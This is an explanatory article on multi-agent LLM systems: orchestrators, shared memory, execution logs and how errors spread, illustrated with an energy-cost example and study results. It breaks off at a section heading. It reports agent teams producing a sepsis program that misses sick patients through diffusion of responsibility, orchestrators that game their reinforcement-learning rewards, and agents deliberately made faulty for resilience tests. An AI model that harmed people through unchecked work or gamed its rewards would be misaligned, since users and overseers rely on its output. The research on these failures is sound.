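# Central orchestrators and shared memory in multi-agent LLM systems: how errors spread and how agents recover

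## What are the orchestrator, the shared store and the execution log?

A multi-agent LLM system is software in which several agents, each running on a large language model (LLM), work on the same task. In one common design, an agent called the orchestrator splits the task into subtasks, assigns them to worker agents, and combines their results. The agents also write to a shared store, a memory outside the models that several agents can read while the task runs. The execution log is the part of that store that records, for each step, which agent acted, which tool it used, with what parameters, and what the tool returned.

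An agent that rereads the execution log may find the step that went wrong and repair it. But a wrong result in the log is also available to every agent that reads it, and the entry may look correct.

### Agents, tool calls and context windows

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. On its own, it only produces text. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes an LLM agent as such a model plus scaffolding, the ordinary software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. The agent repeatedly plans, acts and observes the result. If a programmer has fixed the sequence of steps in advance, Reid and colleagues call the system an LLM workflow instead.

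Most of an agent's actions are tool calls. A tool is a function, such as a database query or a calculation. The model writes a short structured request, and outside software runs the function. *Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol, a public standard for connecting models to tools, gives the example of a weather service. The request names the tool, `get_weather`, and supplies one argument, the location "New York". The server runs the function and returns a line of text with the temperature, along with an `isError` flag set to false. The model chooses among tools using each tool's description and input schema, which is a formal list of the tool's parameters and their types.

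Whatever the model takes into account has to fit into its context window, the limited stretch of text it can process at once. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop as

$$\alpha_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad o_t = E(\alpha_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (\alpha_t, o_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the agent's history at step $t$, $\pi$ is the rule (in practice, the LLM) that picks the next action $\alpha_t$, and $E$ is the environment, which returns an observation $o_t$. The symbol $\oplus$ means the scaffolding appends the new action and observation to the history. When the history outgrows the context window, the system cuts part of it. An agent can therefore lose its own earlier results, which is one reason to keep a record elsewhere. The formula implies that a false observation is part of the input to every later choice as long as it stays in the history.

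### One cycle of an orchestrated system

Suppose a company asks for a report on what it spent on electricity in the third quarter of 2026, in euros. The orchestrator splits the request into four steps:

1. Fetch the quarter's consumption from the meter database.
2. Fetch the average price per kilowatt-hour from a tariff service.
3. Multiply the two.
4. Write the report.

Steps 1 and 2 can run in either order or at the same time. Step 3 needs both results, and step 4 needs the result of step 3.

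Next the orchestrator chooses a worker for each step. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (Guerin, Dehoux and Nakhla, 2026) describes a system at the mining company Eramet that has no hand-written rule for this choice. Each worker is presented to the orchestrator as a tool with a plain-text description, and the orchestrator picks from the descriptions, so delegating a subtask is a tool call. The orchestrator also has to pass on context, in this case the dates and the currency. Reid and colleagues point out that workers generally do not see the whole task. If the instruction to the price worker leaves out "euros", nothing else in that worker's context will supply it.

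The worker then calls its tool. In the Eramet system, the model writes a structured request, and an ordinary program called the dispatcher translates it and runs the service. Before the result reaches the model, software checks the result's format and the caller's permissions and writes to an append-only log. Programs can add to this log but cannot change existing entries, so a correction is a new entry and the mistaken one remains.

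The worker reads the result and reports to the orchestrator, which continues, replans or stops. *PublicAgent*, a system for answering questions from public datasets, is an example of replanning on a task much like the energy report. Its four workers clarify the question, find a dataset, analyse it and write up the findings. Montazeri, Feng and Sha (2025) report that the orchestrator examines the output of every stage, repeats a stage after a temporary failure and returns to an earlier stage when a mismatch persists. The order of the stages is fixed, so the system as a whole is close to a workflow. The Eramet orchestrator stops once it has enough evidence to answer, and its answer comes with a link to the complete trace of the run.

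A run of this kind is fairly small. Guerin and colleagues report that each of four queries at the Eramet site took 6 to 10 model calls and 70 to 130 seconds, and cost 28 to 42 US cents. A weekly performance review took four calls by the orchestrator and six by workers. The orchestrator's first call always contained about 16,200 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, before any data had arrived. The team had no baseline and did not score the answers, so these figures show the size of a run but not its quality.

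### What a log entry contains

Log formats vary. OpenTelemetry, an open project for recording what software does, is still developing its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which have fields for the tool's name, an identifier for the call, the arguments, the result and the type of any error. Tracing a mistake from one agent to another also requires each entry to record the agent, its subtask and the parent step, meaning the step or steps whose output this one builds on. The table shows such an entry for two different runs of the energy report. Step 0 is the orchestrator's division of the task.

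| Field | Run A: badly formatted date | Run B: wrong currency |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 1 | 2 |
| Agent | Consumption worker | Price worker |
| Subtask | Fetch electricity use, July to September 2026 | Fetch average electricity price, July to September 2026 |
| Tool | `query_meters` | `get_tariff` |
| Parameters | start: 01/07/2026; end: 30/09/2026 | start: 2026-07-01; end: 2026-09-30 |
| Result | "Invalid date: use YYYY-MM-DD" | price_per_kwh: 0.18 |
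| Status | Error | Success |
| Parent step | 0 | 0 |

Run A contains an explicit error, a failure that the system reports. The entry shows which parameter caused the rejection and why, so the worker can resend the call with 2026-07-01.

That only works if the rejection reaches the model's context window, and for a time it often did not. Under the Model Context Protocol, a failed call can produce a tool execution error, which comes back as an ordinary result with `isError` set to true, or a protocol error, which goes to the client software around the model. The client may forward a protocol error to the model but doesn't have to, and the protocol's developer guide, *Errors*, describes it as a response the model never sees. Some servers used to report invalid dates as protocol errors. *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a proposal that is now part of the protocol's standard,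 describes an example from Cursor, an AI code editor. When a user gave only a day and month, the model typically filled in the year 2024, then repeated the same rejected call three times because it had received no explanation. The current specification lists a date in the wrong format as a tool execution error and recommends that clients pass such errors to the model.

Run B contains a silent error. The tariff service quotes prices in US dollars unless the caller specifies another currency, which the price worker did not do. Step 3 multiplies 0.18 by a consumption of 2,000,000 kilowatt-hours and gets 360,000, which step 4 prints as euros. At an exchange rate of 1.20 dollars to the euro, the company spent 300,000 euros, so the reported figure is 20% too high. All four entries have the status "success". Reid and colleagues sketch a similar case, in which a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K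 units" on a chart as "105K" and the purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000.

Automatic checks on the form of a result would not catch this error. A tool may publish an output schema, and the Model Context Protocol then requires the server to return results that fit it, but 0.18 would pass as a valid number. Adding a currency field would put "USD" into the log, where an attentive reader could notice it, but the status would still be "success". The silent error would become explicit only if the schema accepted nothing but euros, which would require its author to foresee the mistake.

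A person who doubted the final figure could follow the parent steps back from 4 to 3 to 2 if the log had kept the parameters and results. Many logs omit them. OpenTelemetry makes both fields optional and leaves them off by default, because such content can be sensitive and expensive to store. A default trace of run B would show that `get_tariff` ran without an error, but it would contain nothing about dollars. Guerin and colleagues cite forensic work on deployed systems in which production logs alone were often not enough to establish which tool an agent had called, or with which arguments. Agents therefore may not be able to diagnose a failure from a log that engineers keep for monitoring.

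### Plans, private contexts and lessons

The execution log is easy to confuse with other kinds of memory in the same system, such as the orchestrator's plan. The log records what has already happened, while the plan sets out what should happen and changes as the work proceeds. In the plan for the energy report, for example, step 3 must wait for steps 1 and 2. Some systems also save the plan outside the model. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes Anthropic's account of its research system, in which the lead agent writes its plan to memory at the start because the system truncates any context beyond 200,000 tokens.

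Each worker also has a private context, its own history $h_t$. The price worker may have compared several tariffs there before choosing one. Unless it writes the comparison down, the other workers receive only the number 0.18.

Lessons are notes that a system keeps from one task to the next, for example that the meter database accepts only dates in the form YYYY-MM-DD. A model writes them by interpreting past steps, and its interpretation can be wrong. If run B's mistaken electricity price of 0.18 euros per kilowatt-hour were saved as a lesson, next quarter's report could repeat the mistake. A system can keep a log without keeping lessons. The Eramet prototype has a working audit log, but its long-term memory exists only as a design.

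In practice, one data structure may hold several of these things. Saini and Bishwas (2026), in *One Supervisor, Many Modalities*, describe a state object that contains the user's query, any clarifications and attachments, the context gathered so far, and session data that include execution traces. When one agent finishes, the system saves the whole object under a session number, and the next agent loads an exact copy. Saini and Bishwas present this as a cure for information lost in handovers, and it should help with omissions. It doesn't correct false content, because the copy keeps any error in the original, such as a dollar price without a label. The object may also be too long for the context window of the model that has to read it.

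### Other ways to arrange agents

A central orchestrator is one of five architectures that Kim and colleagues define by who communicates with whom. In the table, $k$ is the number of steps each agent may take, $n$ the number of agents, $r$ the number of orchestrator rounds, $d$ the number of debate rounds and $p$ the number of peer-exchange rounds. The last column shows how the number of model calls grows, leaving out smaller terms.

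| Architecture | Who communicates | Where the answer comes from | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody | One loop with one history | $k$ |
| Independent | Each agent with an aggregator only | The aggregator joins the outputs | $nk$ |
| Centralized | The orchestrator with each worker | The orchestrator combines the results | $rnk$ |
| Decentralized (peer-to-peer) | Every agent with every other | The agents debate until they agree | $dnk$ |
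| Hybrid | The orchestrator with each worker, plus some workers with each other | The orchestrator, after exchanges between peers | $(r+p)nk$ |

A single agent that rereads and criticises its own work is still a single agent under this definition, because all the decisions come from one loop. It would carry out the four steps of the energy report in one context, which would still contain the request for euros when the price arrived. Independent agents would work in parallel without seeing each other's results. In the version that Kim and colleagues tested, the aggregator places their outputs side by side without comparing them, so the combined output could include one report in dollars and another in euros. Peers could argue about the price directly. Which arrangement makes fewer errors depends heavily on the task.

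### Blackboard systems

The shared store has a precedent in the blackboard systems of the 1970s and 1980s, whose history Nii (1986) traces in *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures*. The best-known early example, Hearsay-II, was built to understand speech. Specialist programs, called knowledge sources, posted hypotheses about syllables, words and phrases to a common data structure, and each program ran when the entries there met its conditions. The entries had fixed fields, so the programs could check for a match mechanically. Kim and colleagues see this reliance on structured messages as a limit on applying the old designs to LLM agents, which mostly write to each other in ordinary language. With free text, designers don't have to fix a vocabulary in advance, and an agent can record a finding that nobody anticipated. But each reader has to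 interpret the entry, and two agents can take the same "0.18" to mean different things. Hearsay-II also gave each hypothesis a credibility rating and allowed competing hypotheses about the same stretch of sound. The entry for step 2 in run B contains only the word "success", with no rating or competing entry.

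## Does a central orchestrator make a multi-agent system more reliable?

Every worker's result passes through the orchestrator before it reaches the user, so the orchestrator can catch mistakes that no single worker could notice. In the energy report, only the orchestrator has both the original request for euros and the price of 0.18 returned by the tariff service. But the orchestrator also makes mistakes, and dividing a task adds work. Kim and colleagues found that centralized systems solved about as many tasks as single agents on average across six benchmarks, though they did much better on one and much worse on another.

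### What checking adds

Suppose a task has $n$ independent subtasks and a worker gets each one wrong with probability $p$. The orchestrator catches and repairs a share $d$ of the errors, so a given subtask stays wrong with probability $p(1-d)$. If a single surviving error spoils the final answer, the system fails with probability

$$P(\text{failure}) = 1-(1-p(1-d))^n$$

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, derives this formula for a central orchestrator that reviews all the workers' outputs. With five subtasks and a 10% error rate on each, the system fails 41% of the time if the orchestrator catches no errors ($d=0$) and 14% if it catches 70% of them ($d=0.7$).

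That calculation assumes the orchestrator's only fault is missing some errors. Suppose it also ruins 10% of runs by itself, for example by leaving out a subtask. The chance of success is then 0.90 × 0.859, or 77%, and the failure rate rises from 14% to 23%. The orchestrator would have to ruin about 31% of runs before the system failed as often as it would with no checking.

False alarms are more dangerous. An orchestrator may "correct" a right result, and at an error rate of 10% there are nine right results for every wrong one. If it spoils 5% of the right results while catching 70% of the errors, the system fails 32% of the time. If it spoils more than about 8%, checking introduces more errors than it removes.

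Banu's baseline is a single agent that fails with probability $p$, which makes five unchecked workers look 4.1 times as error-prone. But a single agent that did all five subtasks itself, with the same 10% error rate on each, would also fail 41% of the time, so in this model the failure rate depends on the number of subtasks rather than the number of agents. Dividing the work improves reliability only if the results are checked, or if each worker makes fewer errors because its job is narrower.

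Real errors are also correlated. Reid and colleagues use the term "monoculture collapse" for what happens when agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. Correlation makes it less likely that at least one of the five workers is wrong. If they always failed together, that would happen 10% of the time instead of 41%. But correlation also makes errors harder to catch, because the wrong results match and an orchestrator running on the same model may make the same mistake.

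### Gains on some tasks, losses on others

The formula leaves out coordination overhead, which Kim and colleagues measured. The April 2026 version of their study covers 260 configurations, each combining one model, one architecture and one benchmark. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (eight on two of the benchmarks) and kept the prompts and tools the same for every architecture. Each centralized system had one orchestrator and three workers.

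| Architecture | Tasks solved | Extra turns compared with a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | – |
| Independent | 37.0% | 58% |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 285% |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 263% |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 515% |

The centralized systems averaged 27.7 turns (exchanges of reasoning and response) per task, compared with 7.2 for a single agent, and solved practically the same share of tasks.

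Kim and colleagues report that all architectures had the same budget of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per trial, but some of their other figures are hard to reconcile with an equal budget. A single agent could take at most 10 iterations, while a centralized system's three workers, with three iterations each in up to five rounds, could take 45 in total. Single agents also solved about three times as many tasks per 1,000 tokens as centralized systems. With equal token use and nearly equal success rates, those two numbers would be close. If the centralized systems did get more computing, the comparison is biased in their favor.

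The averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Centralized | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
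| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft | Sequential planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

The software and command-line results rest on only 20 tasks per configuration, so the small loss on SWE-bench Verified could easily be noise.

Traces of the runs suggest why financial analysis and planning had such different results. On a question about a merger, one worker looked at news and regulation, another at company filings and a third at the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent went through the same sources in sequence and covered less. In PlanCraft, by contrast, a single agent could make a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting. The centralized system split this task among three workers, but only one of them was necessary. Of the other two, one was assigned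 the recipe, which takes a single lookup, and the other the inventory, which every agent could already see.

Banu gives a formula for the cost of dividing a strictly sequential task. If each of $k$ steps costs $c_{\text{step}}$, and $h$ handovers each cost $c_{\text{comm}}$ for the message plus $c_{\text{recon}}$ for working out again what the message left out, the total is

$$C = k\,c_{\text{step}} + h\,(c_{\text{comm}} + c_{\text{recon}})$$

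In Banu's made-up example, a bug fix takes three steps of 100 tokens each. One agent uses 300 tokens. Three agents with two handovers of 45 tokens each use 390, with no more information than the single agent had. Unless a worker contributes a new observation or skill, the handovers only add tokens.

Kim and colleagues found that extra agents help little or not at all once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks, and this result held up best in their statistical checks. The threshold is a rough guide, because an orchestrator made results worse on Terminal-Bench even though single agents solved only 34% of the tasks. The nine models in the study are also old by now. They gained almost nothing from an orchestrator on BrowseComp-Plus, but three newer models improved with one: GPT-5.2 went from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3.0 Pro from 36% to 44% and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%.

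In a small test on BrowseComp-Plus, strong workers under a weak orchestrator beat weak workers under a strong one in all three model families, by 2 to 5 percentage points. This suggests that the orchestrator may not need the strongest model, even though the system depends on its plan. However, differences of that size are weak evidence on a benchmark of 100 questions.

### The 17-fold error amplification

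The study's best-known result is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2-fold and centralized systems only 4.4-fold. The 17.2 figure cannot mean 17 times as many wrong answers, because single agents failed 53.4% of the tasks, and a system that failed every task would have only 1.87 times as many failures.

In the April 2026 version, Kim and colleagues call the factor a trace-level measure. They estimate it from the tokens in the execution traces, and it stands for the extra work that arises when coordination between agents fails. For wrong answers they define a separate, task-level ratio, which is the failure rate of the multi-agent system divided by that of the single agent. They put this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. Their own success rates give a different picture:

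| Architecture | Trace-level factor | Task-level ratio, recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 17.2 | 0.630 / 0.534 = 1.18 |
| Decentralized | 7.8 | 0.523 / 0.534 = 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 0.548 / 0.534 = 1.03 |
| Centralized | 4.4 | 0.537 / 0.534 = 1.01 |

Only the independent agents fall within the stated range. The success rates of 46.6% for single agents and 46.3% for centralized systems are averages over four benchmarks, excluding SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Averaging all six gives 45.5% and 43.9%, which moves the centralized ratio to 1.03 but doesn't change the conclusion.

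The trace-level factor did not significantly predict performance either ($p=0.658$) in the regression that Kim and colleagues fitted to all 260 configurations. Its interaction with the single agent's success rate had $p=0.022$, but this was not significant after they corrected for testing many predictors. The regression was a poor test of the factor because each architecture has a single value, used for every model and benchmark. Its effect can therefore hardly be separated from the effects of other differences between architectures, such as the number of turns.

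Banu warns against using these factors in the formula for checking. When errors are rare, the ratio of failures with an orchestrator to failures without one is about $1-d$, so dividing 4.4 by 17.2 would imply that orchestrators catch 74% of errors.

The study's counts of specific kinds of error are more informative about what orchestrators catch. With a centralized orchestrator, agents left out a fact or constraint from earlier in the task in 8.3% of cases, compared with a baseline of 15.8 to 25.2%. The orchestrator made much less difference to accumulated numerical errors, which include unit conversion mistakes. These fell to 18.3% from a baseline of 20.9 to 24.1%, a relative reduction of 12 to 24%. The dollar price in the energy report resembles both kinds of error, because the price worker lost a constraint and the result was in the wrong unit.

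### One faulty worker

An older experiment is often cited in favour of hierarchies. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made one agent in each system unreliable and measured how far the system's score fell. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it would make hard-to-spot errors, or intercepted its messages and replaced some of the lines or sentences, a fifth by default, with wrong ones. The tasks were writing code, solving trick arithmetic problems, translating, and judging which of two texts was better.

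Hierarchical systems lost 5.5% of their performance. Flat systems, in which agents talk as equals, lost 10.5%, and linear systems, in which each agent passes its work to the next, lost 23.7%. The ranking was the same for both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are long superseded.

These numbers are weaker evidence about orchestrators than they seem. The experiment included only two systems of each kind, and one of the two hierarchical systems was a debate in which two agents argue over the same question and a judge decides. Huang and colleagues attribute the resilience of hierarchies to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the same answer. An orchestrator that gives each worker a different subtask usually sees only one version of each answer. In the energy report, for example, it has no second price to compare with 0.18. The faulty agent was also always one that produced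 answers, such as a debater or coder, and never the judge, so the experiment did not measure what happens when the agent at the top is unreliable.

Huang and colleagues also tried two remedies. The Challenger instructs every agent, in its profile, to question the messages it receives. The Inspector is an additional agent that reads and corrects messages between the others. Used together on the two most vulnerable systems, one linear and one flat, they recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance. Deliberate errors sometimes improved results. With GPT-3.5, they raised the debate system's score on judging texts by as much as 12.1%.

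### How orchestrators fail

An orchestrator does much of its work before there are any results to check. It decides what the subtasks are and in which order they run, and a mistake here can make a competent worker fail. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark of office workflows in which agents have different roles, identifies delegation as a major source of errors. Sometimes the responsible agent never hands over the subtask. In other cases it hands it over too early, for instance by asking a tester to check code that does not exist yet, which no tester could do.

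An orchestrator can also choose the wrong worker, and this can become systematic when developers train it by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes orchestrators that learn to send nearly everything to one worker because it is slightly better than average. Others stop delegating and behave like a single agent. The survey found no general fix for over-reliance on one worker. Orchestrators are less likely to stop delegating if developers phase out the extra reward for delegating instead of removing it abruptly.

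An orchestrator can choose the right worker but leave out information the worker needs. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* lists this as another recurring failure, and the missing "euros" in the energy report is an example. A developer using the framework PraisonAI complained that agents repeatedly worked on the placeholder address example.com instead of the domain in their instructions. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which collects such complaints, classifies this one as choosing the wrong agent, though it looks more like a lost constraint. Problems with orchestration and execution make up 22.0% of the issues in that collection.

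An orchestrator can also keep a system running without making progress. In *On the Reliability of LLM Orchestration Under Horizontal Knowledge Partitioning*, Osama, Ehab and AbuElkheir (2026) gave an LLM orchestrator a logic puzzle about matching residents, pets and drinks to four houses. Each of three workers had only some of the rules, and the orchestrator chose which worker to query and what to ask. When the workers were conventional logic programs, which made no invalid deductions, the orchestrator kept sending similar queries. Only 5 of 31 rounds added anything to the shared store before the run stopped without a solution.

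The same orchestrator solved the puzzle when the workers were LLMs. But the workers ruled out possibilities that their own rules did not allow them to rule out, 4 times with instructions in plain language and 12 times with instructions in a logical notation, so some of the apparent success may have come from lucky guesses. The evidence comes from a single puzzle, and the orchestrator did solve it with the logic programs as workers once Osama and colleagues added a check on each planning step and a review of the plan. Their method for detecting a stall is simple enough to use elsewhere. Ordinary software compares the shared store before and after each round and counts the rounds in which nothing changed.

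A system can also stop too early. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* includes a report that a chain of agents in Flowise ended after the first agent. It also includes the reverse case, an AutoGen program that kept running after an agent had ended the conversation. Both look like ordinary software bugs, but deciding when enough work has been done also takes judgment. None of the papers in the reinforcement-learning survey explicitly trains an orchestrator to make that decision.

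An orchestrator can fail to use a right answer that other agents have given it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) counts 1,702 traces in which the structure of a discussion, its moderator or its rules caused or worsened a failure. In 1,379 of them, the top-level agent or step chose badly, left a conflict unresolved or amplified an error. A narrower group of 219 traces ended in a wrong answer even though the other agents had provided the signals for a better one.

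Retrying does not repair most of these failures. *OrchestraBench* (2026) planted five kinds of failure, taken from a taxonomy called MAST, in a chain of arithmetic steps carried out by Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 30 runs for each kind. Retrying repaired failed tool calls, but it never rescued a run in which irrelevant material had entered the context, two workers' results conflicted, or an agent had acted too soon. This is partly because the experiment left the planted failure in the prompt at each retry. An orchestrator that repeats a step with the same faulty instructions has much the same problem.

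### When subtasks depend on each other

The formula for checking assumes independent subtasks, but the parts of real tasks often have to fit together. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection*, give a bound on how much a system can lose when they do not. They write the value of the whole result as

$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i(x_i) + \sum_{(i,j)} \psi_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $x_i$ is the output of worker $i$, and $u_i$ is how good that output is on its own terms. The term $\psi_{ij}$ is what the whole gains or loses from the way two outputs fit together. Both depend on how the orchestrator has divided the task, a division that Chen and colleagues call $\tau$. Let $\kappa$ be the largest size that any $\psi_{ij}$ can have, positive or negative, and let $d_{\max}$ be the largest number of other workers whose outputs interact with any one worker's. (It has nothing to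 do with the share $d$ of errors caught.)

Their Lemma 1 concerns a worker that changes its output while the others keep theirs. The value of the whole then changes by as much as the worker's own score does, give or take at most

$$\eta_c \le 2\,d_{\max}\,\kappa$$

This is because at most $d_{\max}$ of the fitting terms involve this worker. Each term lies between $-\kappa$ and $+\kappa$, so together they can change by at most $2\kappa d_{\max}$. If the coupling is weak, a worker that improves its own part by more than this amount also improves the whole, even if it doesn't know what the other workers are doing.

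Corollary 1 turns this into a guarantee for the finished result. Suppose the workers stop at a point $x^*$ where none of them could raise its own score by more than $2d_{\max}\kappa$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[U(x^*)] \ge J_{\text{loc}}(\tau) - \tfrac{5}{2}\,N\,d_{\max}\,\kappa$$

where $J_{\text{loc}}(\tau)$ is the sum of the best scores the workers could reach separately. The factor of 5/2 has two parts. Each of the $N$ workers may fall short of its best by $2d_{\max}\kappa$. There are also at most $N d_{\max}/2$ pairs, since each pair involves two workers, and each pair can cost at most $\kappa$.

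The bound is loose. For example, if five workers each have a part worth 1, then $J_{\text{loc}}=5$. If each part has to fit with two others and a bad fit lowers the value by at most 0.1, the guaranteed value is 5 − 2.5 × 5 × 2 × 0.1 = 2.5. If a bad fit can lower it by 0.2, the guarantee falls to zero. Yet if every worker did its own part perfectly, bad fits could reduce the value by only 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second. Most of the amount subtracted in the bound comes from allowing the workers to stop short of their best.

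The bound describes a trade-off for an orchestrator. Smaller subtasks may be easier to do well, which raises $J_{\text{loc}}$, but more of them have to fit together. In the energy report, consumption and price barely depend on each other, but the price and the written report must use the same currency. If they don't, the whole report is wrong, so $\kappa$ is about as large as the value of the report and the bound guarantees nothing. The orchestrator can remove this coupling by writing "euros" into both subtasks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended tasks may not satisfy their assumptions, which include a known limit on the coupling and a finite number of possible outputs.

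### Diffusion of responsibility

Dividing a task can also leave nobody in charge of the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The manager split a programming job into eight modules and gave one to each coder. The coders could not talk to one another.

The first job was to produce a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The instructions set two goals, catching at least 95% of cases and keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but no program could meet both. Treatment cost $4,000, and treating 27 of the 28 patients with sepsis in the test set would already have brought the average to $1,445. A team's lower score therefore shows how far its compromise between lives and money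 departed from the one the same model made alone, and is not an error in the sense of the earlier formula.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second job, building a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation while attracting views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing a model on its own, or a team on one job, is therefore a poor way to predict how a team will do on another job.

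Srinivasan and colleagues explain much of the sepsis gap by diffusion of responsibility, a term from social psychology for people's tendency to do less when others could act instead. A coder with one module may never run the assembled program, and so never see that it sends sick patients home. One that does see it may treat the problem as somebody else's. To test this, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. They then checked how much of each arrangement's advantage over the ordinary team remained after allowing for those three behaviours:

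| Arrangement | Gain in share of cases caught, in points | Gain after allowing for the three behaviours | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 3 | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 14 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 | 12 | 62% |

The gain from the group chat was not statistically significant. The analysis is also not a clean test of cause and effect, because the three behaviours were not randomly assigned. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support every label with a quotation.

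The two measures that worked best both start with the manager. Before dividing the job, it writes a document stating what the finished system must do to be safe, and every coder receives a copy. It also names one coder as safety lead, who is responsible for the assembled program and can change any file. The lead restores the testing and repair that a single agent would have done, while the document seems to make each coder more cautious within its own module. Together, the two measures brought the sepsis teams back to the level of single agents across the models.

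More obvious remedies did not reliably close the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues had coders review one another's modules, had the manager review them, and told reviewers to look for safety problems in particular. They also told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program, and in another version required coders to report any concern to the manager. Many people would expect a central orchestrator to provide something close to this last remedy. It probably failed because a coder that never runs the assembled program has nothing to report.

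The recommender results support the same conclusion, but less clearly. The document and the lead together brought teams to within a few points of single agents for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams remained 8 points behind. Testing, noticing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7, so something other than diffusion of responsibility must have affected the other teams.

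## How does one agent's mistake reach the final answer?

A mistake reaches the final answer when later steps build on it and none of them replaces it. From one step to the next, it can stay the same, change form, grow, shrink or disappear. In run B of the energy report, most of these things happen to the dollar price within a few steps.

### The currency error, step by step

The orchestrator's instruction leaves out "euros", so it is incomplete but not false. The price worker also omits the currency from its tool call, and the tariff service returns the price in dollars, 0.18, instead of in euros, 0.15. The number is still correct, but anyone using it has to know that it is in dollars.

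The multiplication in step 3 leaves the relative error at 20% but increases the gap from 3 cents to 60,000 euros. Step 4 then adds a euro sign to the unlabelled number, which makes the stated amount false and leaves a reader of the finished report with no reason to ask about the currency.

Whether the error grows further depends on what the company does with the figure. Suppose the first two quarters cost 310,000 and 290,000 euros, and both figures are right.

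| Use of the figure | Correct value (euros) | Reported value (euros) | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the third quarter | 300,000 | 360,000 | 20% too high |
| Total for three quarters | 900,000 | 960,000 | 6.7% too high |
| Rise since the second quarter | 10,000 | 70,000 | 7 times the correct value |

Adding correct numbers to a wrong one makes the error smaller relative to the result, but subtracting a similar number makes it relatively larger because the true change is small. An agent that then has to explain an apparent rise of 70,000 euros may well invent a cause.

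The chance of correcting the mistake also varies by step. The price worker could have called the service again and specified a currency. The agent at step 3 receives two numbers and multiplies them properly, so it has no mistake of its own to correct. The orchestrator could see in the log that the call named no currency, but it would recognize the mistake only if it knew or suspected that the service defaults to dollars.

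### A two-state model

A simple model ignores these differences and treats every step alike. After each step the work is either correct or wrong. A correct state goes wrong with probability $p$, and the next step repairs a wrong state with probability $c$. If $e_t$ is the probability that the work is wrong after $t$ steps, then

$$e_{t+1} = (1-c)\,e_t + p\,(1-e_t)$$

Starting from a correct state, this gives

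$$e_t = \frac{p}{p+c}\Bigl[1-(1-p-c)^t\Bigr]$$

With $p=0.05$ and no repair, 64% of runs are wrong after 20 steps, and the share keeps climbing towards 100%. With a repair chance of $c=0.2$ at each step, the share of wrong runs reaches 15% after five steps and levels off at $p/(p+c)$, which is 20%. Even a modest chance of repair therefore greatly reduces the error rate in a long task, but it can't bring the rate to zero because each step can also introduce a new error.

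In this model, the effect of an early mistake also fades over time. The difference in error probability between a run that starts wrong and one that starts right is multiplied by $1-p-c$ at each step. That factor is 0.75 in this example, so the difference is 24 percentage points after five steps and 6 after ten. Experiments that plant an error and compare the results with clean runs measure this difference, which can be small in a system that often fails for other reasons.

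The most serious omission is again correlated error, since copies of one model tend to miss the same mistakes. Suppose half of all new errors are undetectable to every copy, while each step repairs any other error with probability 0.4. The average repair rate for new errors is still 0.2, but after 20 steps 42% of runs are wrong instead of 20%, and the share keeps rising as the undetectable errors accumulate.

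Different models also make some of the same mistakes. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

In the model, a 1% error and a sevenfold error are also the same state, and work passes along a single chain. Real agents often read messages from several others and may receive the same claim more than once.

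### Spread through a network of messages

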